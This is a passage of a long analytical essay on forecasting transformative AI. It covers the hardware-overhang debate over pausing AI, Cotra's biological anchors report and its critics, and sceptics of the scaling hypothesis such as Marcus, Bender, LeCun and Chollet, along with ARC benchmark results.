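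This evidence is useful but limited. Governments rarely ban a technology and then lift the ban completely, so there are few cases to learn from. AI Impacts takes this rarity as another reason not to expect a jump, since a temporary ban would probably become permanent or give way to lasting rules.

One commenter on the 2024 post estimated that after a three-year pause, a company could train a model with 32,000 times the effective compute. The commenter multiplied 64-fold gains from both chips and algorithms by an eightfold rise in spending. The chip estimate was based on three generations in three years, each four times better than the last. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, chips would improve only about 2.8-fold, and the first run after the pause could be about 23 times larger with the same rise in spending. AI chips may improve faster than that. But on Epoch AI's trend, the largest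 runs grow 64- to 125-fold in three years without a pause, so the commenter's figure greatly exaggerates the jump.

### AI progress as a source of chips

The argument for speed assumes that the supply of chips would grow at the same rate whatever AI developers did. AI Impacts objects that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors (GPUs) and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialized chips, so a pause would slow investment in chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that a pause would reduce spending on algorithms and infrastructure, and the number of people entering the field. Catching up on all of these at once would probably take longer than a few months.

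How much a pause would reduce demand for chips depends on what it covers. Commenters replied that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs, so companies would still need chips to run existing models, gamers would still buy graphics cards, and research on better algorithms would continue. This reply is strong if the pause is narrow, and it suggests that a pause that also covered chip production would leave less of an overhang. One commenter preferred to target chip factories directly, arguing that software could not easily make up for a five-year delay in opening one.

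The same reasoning counts against rushing. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely pointed out that Altman's plans to expand chip manufacturing conflicted with the overhang argument, because if an overhang was dangerous, making chips more plentiful would increase the danger.

By 2026 this objection had become much stronger. Successful models had drawn enormous investment into chips and data centres, and companies were arranging to build and restart nuclear plants to supply the electricity. Faster AI progress had helped create the hardware it was supposed to outpace. Larger training runs use up some of the surplus that Jones described, but the chips remain when training ends, and a larger stock of them can run more copies of the next model.

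## Forecasting transformative AI from compute: the biological anchors report

Jones had asked how large a training run companies could afford. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a transformative model would need and when somebody could pay for it. Her long calculation, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), circulated as a draft from the summer of 2020, and many people in AI safety used it to form their expectations of when transformative AI would arrive.

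Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. By "transformative" she meant a model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30. She then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending forward to estimate when someone could afford to train one.

### Six ways to measure a brain

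The human brain is the only known example of the kind of intelligence Cotra had in mind, so she used it and its origins as reference points, or anchors. Her central estimate was that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Anchor | Operations needed in 2020 (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
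| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, or about a billion seconds. This comes to 10²⁴ operations, only three times what GPT-3's training used. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because neural networks learn much less efficiently than people; GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. She then raised it again, arguing that if very cheap training runs were enough, some company would already have made a fortune from one.

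The evolution anchor is an estimate of the operations performed by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, that some 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that each performed 10,000 operations a second. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

The other anchors base the model's size on the brain and the amount of training on scaling laws. Cotra expected a transformative model to perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs usually fall short of nature's. The ratio of operations to parameters is fairly stable across current networks and implies that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. The genome anchor assumes the same number of operations but only 750 million parameters, the number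 of bytes in human DNA.

Cotra doubted the genome anchor because it implied that some feats nobody had achieved would be cheap. She estimated that it would cost roughly $200 million to train a model about as complex as a small animal's brain to learn new video games as fast as a person. If the genome set the number of parameters, the cost would be under $3 million, and somebody would probably have done it already.

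Cotra set the weights by judgment. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and gave an 80 percent chance that the amount of compute it implied, or less, would be enough. If no anchor was large enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### Effective horizon length

The three neural network anchors differ only in effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how long the model must act before its performance can be evaluated in training. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, she defined it as the average amount of data needed to tell "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance." She measured it in subjective seconds, each being the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second, or three to four words for a reader.

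Predicting the next token has a horizon of about one subjective second, since the answer comes immediately. Running a company might have a horizon of years. Cotra's short range runs from 1 second to 17 minutes, her medium range from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and her long range from about 12 days to 32 years.

Ajeya Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A transformative model would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. That suggests a long horizon. But people can judge many actions without waiting for the final result, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota agent beat professionals with a horizon of about 2 minutes in a game that lasts about 20 minutes.

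A real task mixes many timescales, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra considered a case where each timescale is ten times longer than the last, and training devotes a fixed share of the remaining examples to each, starting with the shortest. A share of 80 percent gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, and 20 percent gives 4.4 years.

The horizon enters the formula

operations = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

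F is the number of operations per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, gives the number of separate data points the model needs. Cotra drew the exponent largely from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that data should grow roughly as P^0.74. A 2022 correction raised their exponent to about 1. For a model of GPT-3's size, the formula gives 1.7 trillion data points, more than five times the number of tokens GPT-3 saw.

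*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* questions whether anyone can measure horizons well enough for this purpose. Even expert teams have published scaling exponents that were probably wrong, and an error in the exponent is hard to distinguish from a difference in the horizon. Cotra therefore had little choice but to spread her weights across nine orders of magnitude.

### From a model's size to a year

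The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight, and its central horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. At 8.8 hours each, that is roughly 650 billion years of subjective experience. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, this takes 2 × 10³⁵ operations.

Cotra's stated median is about seven times lower, at 3 × 10³⁴. She combined full probability distributions, so her median need not equal the product of the central values. Her figure is still about 100 billion times GPT-3's training compute.

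Three trends close the gap. According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* traces the two-year doubling to an estimate of what companies would pay for a whole project and how much of that would go to the final run. For the medium horizon, she also expected better algorithms to halve the required compute every two years, but only until they had cut it a thousandfold.

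The table uses a simplified version of these assumptions, in which the limits take effect abruptly and US GDP grows 3 percent a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Operations per dollar | Largest budget | Operations affordable | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
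| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | 8 × 10¹⁹ | $430 billion | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The two amounts meet in about 2044. Starting from 2 × 10³⁵ operations would delay the date to about 2050, because by then spending has reached its limit and algorithms have stopped improving.

Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated roughly an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probability was too high for the next few years, since data, testing or regulation could delay it, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found another way to build it.

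### The 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra brought her forecast for transformative AI forward by about a decade. She now put its probability at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 (up from 15 percent), 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly help build ones that could do the rest.

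Her next reason was that this also weakened the case for long horizons. Programs give quick feedback and the internet has a lot of code, so a model could perhaps speed up AI research without first learning to master new skills as efficiently as a person does. She had seen little evidence that training this ability now took less compute, but she doubted that it had to come first. She therefore gave explicit weight to the new possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, would suffice.

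The 2020 model extended past trends in hardware and algorithms, but AI itself could speed up that progress. Profitable AI products would attract more money for research, and AI systems might do some of that research.

Cotra listed the continued success of scaling only after these. Deep learning had gone two more years without stalling, but this raised her confidence only modestly, because she had already assigned an 80 percent chance in the original model that scaling up 2020 methods would work. A forecaster who had doubted scaling in 2020 should have updated more on the same evidence. She also cited progress on some benchmarks that was faster than forecasters had expected, and found that she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

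A few considerations pointed the other way, including the disappointing commercial uses of language models, though ChatGPT made that one much weaker within months.

Readers found it odd that, in the new estimates, the probability of transformative AI rises by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that a drop could make sense because spending could not keep growing so fast. By the 2040s a training run might cost tens of billions of dollars, and further increases would be much harder. Her critics accepted that growth would slow but doubted that anyone could know it would happen around 2040.

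### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing that a brain and a computer program use computation in different ways, so the amount the brain uses is little help in estimating what an unknown algorithm will need. He compared Cotra's work to a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 based on when computers would match the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky argued that even if Moravec was right about the brain and the computers, he had no grounds for believing that a given amount of computation would produce a given result.

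Yudkowsky also suspected that the approach whose cost Cotra had estimated would not work. He guessed that if someone scaled the exact GPT design up to the size of her brain-sized model, its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3's. He found it suspicious, too, that she had arrived at a date 30 years away, since forecasters have long joked that AI is always 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of this criticism but thought it missed the report's purpose. He wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that transformative AI would almost certainly not come from one giant run of blind trial and error. But he argued that if this wasteful method would work and would be affordable by 2060, people would have about 40 years to find either the money for it or a better method, and it would be mildly surprising if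 they found neither.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the 2036 figure below 10 percent or above 50. He lowered his estimates somewhat because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast, arguing that a forecast that missed by a few decades still looked much better than the common assumption that AI was nowhere near.

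Karnofsky's argument holds even if researchers invent something new, because a better algorithm only brings the date forward. But it assumes that the expensive method works, which Yudkowsky doubted. If no amount of scale and data would produce a transformative model, the cost of that scale can't be used to estimate the latest date by which one will arrive. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about the scaling hypothesis at least as much as about brains.

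Treating the estimate as an upper bound also limits its use in planning, because a late upper bound is no reason to expect transformative AI to arrive late. Cotra recognized the argument that her dates were too cautious, but thought other obstacles roughly cancelled it out, and used the median as a rough central estimate. Readers who planned around 2050 were therefore using the median as she did, but the argument that it was an upper bound could not justify that use.

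Later evidence counts against Yudkowsky's specific guess about GPT, but not conclusively. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen well below that of GPT-3.5, GPT-3's successor, although it changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the later models differ in design and training from the one he described, and nobody has trained a dense model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

### How fast algorithms improve

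Algorithmic progress turned out to be the most important input to Cotra's forecast, though it was the one she had studied least. She wrote in 2020 that she had done very little research on it. Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, noted that she had also spent relatively little time on hardware prices and spending. She had put most of her effort into estimating how much compute a model would need.

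Her main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. The newest needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the required compute had halved about every 16 months.

Cotra chose slower rates, with halving times of two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark but could not yet test methods on a transformative model, which might also need progress in several areas at once. She acknowledged that others might reasonably adjust the rate in the opposite direction.

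In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) compared Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress with Epoch AI's later estimate that algorithms were making training about 3 times as efficient each year.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 1.2-fold | 3.5 years |
| Cotra, short-horizon and genome anchors | 1.3-fold | 3 years |
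| Cotra, other anchors | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, as cited by Alexander | 3-fold | 7.6 months |

Alexander explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's accuracy was impressive in 2012 but soon became an easy target. Researchers had already found the large improvements there, while much more remained to be found at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown had hinted at this in 2020, when they found faster gains for some transformers and game-playing systems.

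The threefold rate is less secure than it looks in the table. Patel and Han's small models gained 44-fold from better data and designs over six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. But their experiments used tiny budgets, and some improvements may help only in large runs. Both rates are still well above Cotra's.

### Which input failed?

The report's five-year forecasts of price and spending held up well. It forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which implies 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶, although errors in the price and the budget could have offset each other.

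According to the figures Alexander uses, Cotra's model underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The model had it growing 3.6-fold a year, while these figures put the real growth at 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the shortfall comes from algorithms and the rest from raw compute, including longer training runs. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a successor to Cotra's model and found that its forecast moved to 2030.

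Alexander concludes that misestimating one parameter can ruin a project that gets nearly everything else right. The simplified medium-horizon calculation shows another problem with Cotra's treatment of algorithms, besides the rate.

| Change to the calculation | Year when the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, up to 1,000-fold in total | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, with no limit | 2032 |
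| The same, and raw compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 | 2030 |

Raising the rate of algorithmic progress alone does not change the forecast date, because at threefold a year algorithms would reach the thousandfold limit in 2026, and further progress would then depend on hardware and spending. Removing the limit as well moves the date to the early 2030s, but by then algorithms would have to have improved several hundred thousandfold since 2020. The corrected forecast therefore rests on the assumption that improvements on this scale are possible.

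Some critics had anticipated the weakness. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and said that its forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought progress would be faster and criticized the use of single numbers for uncertain rates. If Cotra had used ranges, the model would have given more weight to early dates. Instead, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

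A reply to Alexander on LessWrong disputed that the rest of the model had worked. Its author thought estimating the compute a transformative model needs was the hard part, and that Cotra had got it badly wrong. He or she argued that counting the neural activity of worms had no bearing on how humans evolved, so including it among the anchors should have cast doubt on the others. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, but not when nobody knows whether any of them works. Alexander had answered a similar worry by saying that the extreme anchors cancel out and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves that anchor without independent support.

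The same critic argued that something close to the change of method Yudkowsky expected happened when companies began giving models more computation for each answer. Alexander regards this as a kink in the trend, too small to count as a new paradigm. OpenAI's record partly supports the critic, since most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining. Cotra's model had no separate term for such progress. Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but he expected it to come from a new paradigm, and most of the progress so far has come from scaling up neural networks.

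Others valued the framework but not the anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, put his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same model could produce either 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, but said that working through this model had changed his intuitions.

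Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience that goes into each piece of feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. Alexander confuses the two when he says that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and were moving, in early 2026, toward tasks that take a day. Models that learn mostly by predicting the next token and then handle day-long tasks are evidence that short-horizon training achieves more than Cotra expected.

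Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI have not yet been tested directly. If algorithms did improve threefold a year after 2020, Grok-3's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, which is a hundredth of the short-horizon median and far below the medium-horizon median. A transformative model trained with effective compute near that level would mean that most of her anchors overestimated the compute needed and that her rate of algorithmic progress was too slow.

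## Researchers and sceptics who rejected the scaling hypothesis

Cotra thought there was an 80 percent chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually be enough for transformative AI. Most academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP) would probably have found that figure much too high. The best measurement of their views is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey conducted in May and June 2022. It asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with 32 statements about the field, and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree with each.

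### What language researchers believed

The statement on scaling was that, with any compute and data that "could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of ..." would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP." Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, even weakly. On average, respondents had predicted that 47 percent would, the largest gap between prediction and reality in the survey. The survey also found that 72 percent thought the field focused too much on scale.

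Half the respondents thought explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 percent thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Sixty-one percent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to take clear inspiration from recent decades of linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who found little such inspiration in the most-cited systems of 2022.

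Yet 57 percent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI, and 58 percent agreed that AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers. Many respondents apparently thought scale was important but insufficient. A single important problem that needed a new technique would make the scaling statement false, so even people who held the weak form of the scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, could have rejected the statement.

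The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those eligible. Random error on the 17 percent figure would be about 4 points, far too little to explain a gap of 30. Self-selection is a bigger worry. About 37 percent of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, and 73 percent worked in academia. Fifty-eight percent lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of members of the field's professional association. It is hard to tell which way this biased the answers. Academics were more likely than people in industry to think private firms had too much influence, which tended to go with worries about scale. But Americans were about twice as likely as Europeans to think a text-only model could understand language, which tended to go with support for scaling.

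The survey is therefore good evidence that publishing academics mostly rejected a strong claim about scale, but weak evidence about the views of the engineers who were training the largest models. Scepticism also persisted after ChatGPT's release. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields and found that only 29 percent considered current language systems intelligent. The two surveys put different questions to different groups, so their results do not show a trend.

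### Words without a world

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that predicting text gives a system no model of the world. OpenAI would not give them access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran their prompts. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports 157 tests. One prompt described a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another test, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

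Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, attributed the first answer to the prompt's resemblance to stories in which someone swallows a drink they cannot smell, which often end in a death. In their view, GPT-3 had learned only such correlations between words, so it had never inferred that grape juice is a drink.

They anticipated the reply that GPT-3 had the knowledge and only needed a better prompt. When they recast the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 chose the right answer. But a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. This was strong evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable but weaker evidence that it lacked understanding, since a prompt to continue a story does not tell the program to keep it sensible.

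Marcus broadened the case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He argued that the scaling laws measured word prediction rather than comprehension, and that they were only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He suspected that deep learning was already approaching diminishing returns. He proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, which applies explicit rules to any value of a variable, as in algebra. As evidence, he cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so memorized moves are useless. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of 3 to 1.

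In June 2022 Scott Alexander retested the earlier examples and reported in *My Bet* that a newer version of GPT-3 answered five to seven of nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Some people suspected that OpenAI had corrected well-known failures by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had described a question that now got the same sensible answer every time. Alexander therefore also tried a similar example for each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign of cheating.

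In a reply quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But Alexander had called the newer model a bigger GPT-3, while Marcus referred to it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. The retest therefore cannot separate the effect of size from that of the extra training.

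Most of the specific failures disappeared within about two years in systems of the same general kind, so they did not reveal a permanent limit of text predictors. The forecast of a wall was also inaccurate if it meant that abilities would stall, because OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics by 2026. A narrower forecast, of diminishing returns from pretraining, was more accurate, at least for the slow years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI, a claim that is compatible with a great deal of progress short of AGI.

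### A bet about a llama

*My Bet* also announced a wager on image generators. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 model, could produce all the objects in a request but often gave them the wrong properties. For instance, it put lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Alexander expected a few more months of research to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought that a fix required an internal model of the world and that the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

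Alexander bet $100 that by June 2025 a model would get at least three of five prompts right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. One prompt was for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results.

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Staff of Surge, a data-labelling company |
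| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander; Branwen, the agreed judge, concurred |

Alexander declared victory in September 2022. He counted three successes, but Surge's staff counted only one, and he had to withdraw the claim after readers objected. He eventually won, after about three years rather than a few months.

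The result refutes Vitor's claim as Vitor stated it, unless ChatGPT 4o was already a general intelligence. It is weaker evidence for scale, because OpenAI had moved image generation into its chat model, which changed the design as well as the size. The prompts were also fairly short. The winning model still made mistakes when Alexander asked it for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven holding a key. Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and tries to remember it all.

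### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru led a critique that combined a theory of language with an argument about costs. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, whereas a language model trains only on forms. People use language to convey intentions to listeners whose beliefs they try to guess, and nothing in the training data gives a model that experience. Readers find the output coherent because they are used to looking for a mind behind words. The paper therefore describes a model as a "stochastic parrot", which combines word sequences by probability "without any reference to meaning".

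This explains why fluent text fools people, and the warning was useful. The step from "trained on form" to "has no access to meaning" is more doubtful, because the forms may contain enough information to reconstruct much of what produced them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this on the board game Othello, which is far simpler than the world. They trained a transformer only on lists of moves, with no depiction of the board. They could work out where the pieces stood from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

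Bender and colleagues also held that language models succeed only at tasks a system can do by manipulating linguistic form. If so, those tasks turned out to include programming and research mathematics, so the claim no longer sets much of a limit on what models can do. It may still be true as a claim about meaning, since better test scores cannot establish whether a system that proves a theorem means anything by it. The argument also applies less well to many later models, which train on images and on feedback about whether their actions worked.

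Bender and colleagues objected to the environmental and social harms of large language models. They cited an estimate that one machine translation experiment, which included an automated search for a good network design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They argued that the benefits go mainly to people who are already well off, while climate change first hurts people such as the inhabitants of the Maldives, whose language no comparable model served. They also warned that running models might eventually use far more energy than training them, that text from the internet overrepresents dominant and often prejudiced views, and that developers could not document such large datasets. They wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could properly document.

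Developers did the opposite, and energy use rose. Data centres consumed about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects about 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for roughly three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). These totals do not show whether the benefits justify the energy use, but the concern about energy has become more relevant as AI has scaled up. In 2022, 60 percent of the NLP researchers surveyed already thought the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern.

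### Planning and world models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and did not want to return to symbolic AI. He objected instead to the kind of network and the way it learned. In May 2022, days after de Freitas tweeted that the game was over, LeCun wrote that scaling was "necessary but not sufficient", in a statement reproduced in *Human Level AI* (2022). He argued that some fundamental concepts were missing and that, since nobody knew how many, nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

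LeCun proposed an alternative that summer in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It combines a predictive world model with intrinsic motivation and "hierarchical joint embedding architectures", according to the abstract reproduced in Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A joint embedding network predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignores unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. The agent would use these predictions to choose between possible actions. Wollowski's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2024) quotes LeCun's aim of building machines whose behaviour comes from intrinsic objectives rather than hard-wired programs, external supervision or external rewards.

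In later talks LeCun added a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a 1,000-token answer would succeed 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer less than once in 20,000 attempts.

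The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if errors are permanent. By 2025, companies were training models to reason at length before answering, and these models often detected a mistake and backtracked. Longer reasoning tends to improve their answers, whereas the formula implies that it should make them less likely to be correct. The claim that systems built on token prediction cannot carry out long plans has therefore proved false for software and mathematics. It is harder to tell from this evidence how far the claim holds for robots and other physical tasks.

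LeCun's more general claim has held up, since the leading systems needed more than a bigger text predictor. But much of what they added was reinforcement learning with external rewards, which his own design was meant to do without.

### Skill bought with data

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made an objection that no single impressive result can answer. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguished skill from intelligence. Someone who plays chess well must have learned the game with a general ability that would serve for much else, so for people skill is a fair sign of intelligence. A developer can instead "buy" the skill for a machine, with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, the formula he gave is roughly

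intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)]

A task's difficulty is high when it differs greatly from anything the system has encountered. A system scores well if it needs little preparation for such tasks, but badly if it has practised on millions of similar problems, even when it gets every answer right.

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions that people have from early childhood. If bigger training runs only increased skill without improving the ability ARC measures, they should not have raised ARC scores much.

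Language models' scores on the first ARC-AGI test stayed low for several years. When ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, announced results for an early version of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, it put GPT-3 at 0 percent and GPT-4o at 5 percent. Chollet and colleagues gave the first score for the second test in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), and the ARC Prize Foundation gave the first score for the third in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The latest results are from Mowshowitz's posts *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

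| Test | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3, early version | December 2024 | 76% to 88%, depending on compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models | March 2026 | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
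| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |

The jump on ARC-AGI-1 from GPT-4o to o3 is the most informative result in the table. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, so better text prediction cannot explain the jump. The gain came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning on each puzzle, and OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. Chollet was right that enlarging pretraining would not solve ARC by itself, at least at the sizes anyone tried.

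Anyone who took ARC as proof that AI systems could not handle unfamiliar puzzles was wrong. AI systems took less time to do well on each harder version, and scores on the third rose from under 1 percent to over 70 percent in eight months. Humans could complete every environment in that version when it was released.

A high score does not establish whether the models are now intelligent in Chollet's sense, because it leaves out the denominator of his formula, which includes prior knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard one. The adaptation is arguably prior knowledge supplied by people. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the first ARC test, which is nearly solved, to examine whether a model that finds a rule can reuse it on closely related problems, as it should if it has acquired the skill.

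Chollet's distinction matters less for safety than for science. A system that needed enormous amounts of practice to learn to break into computers could do as much damage as one that learned from three examples. Learning efficiency becomes important when developers want to know how a system will cope with situations nobody prepared it for.

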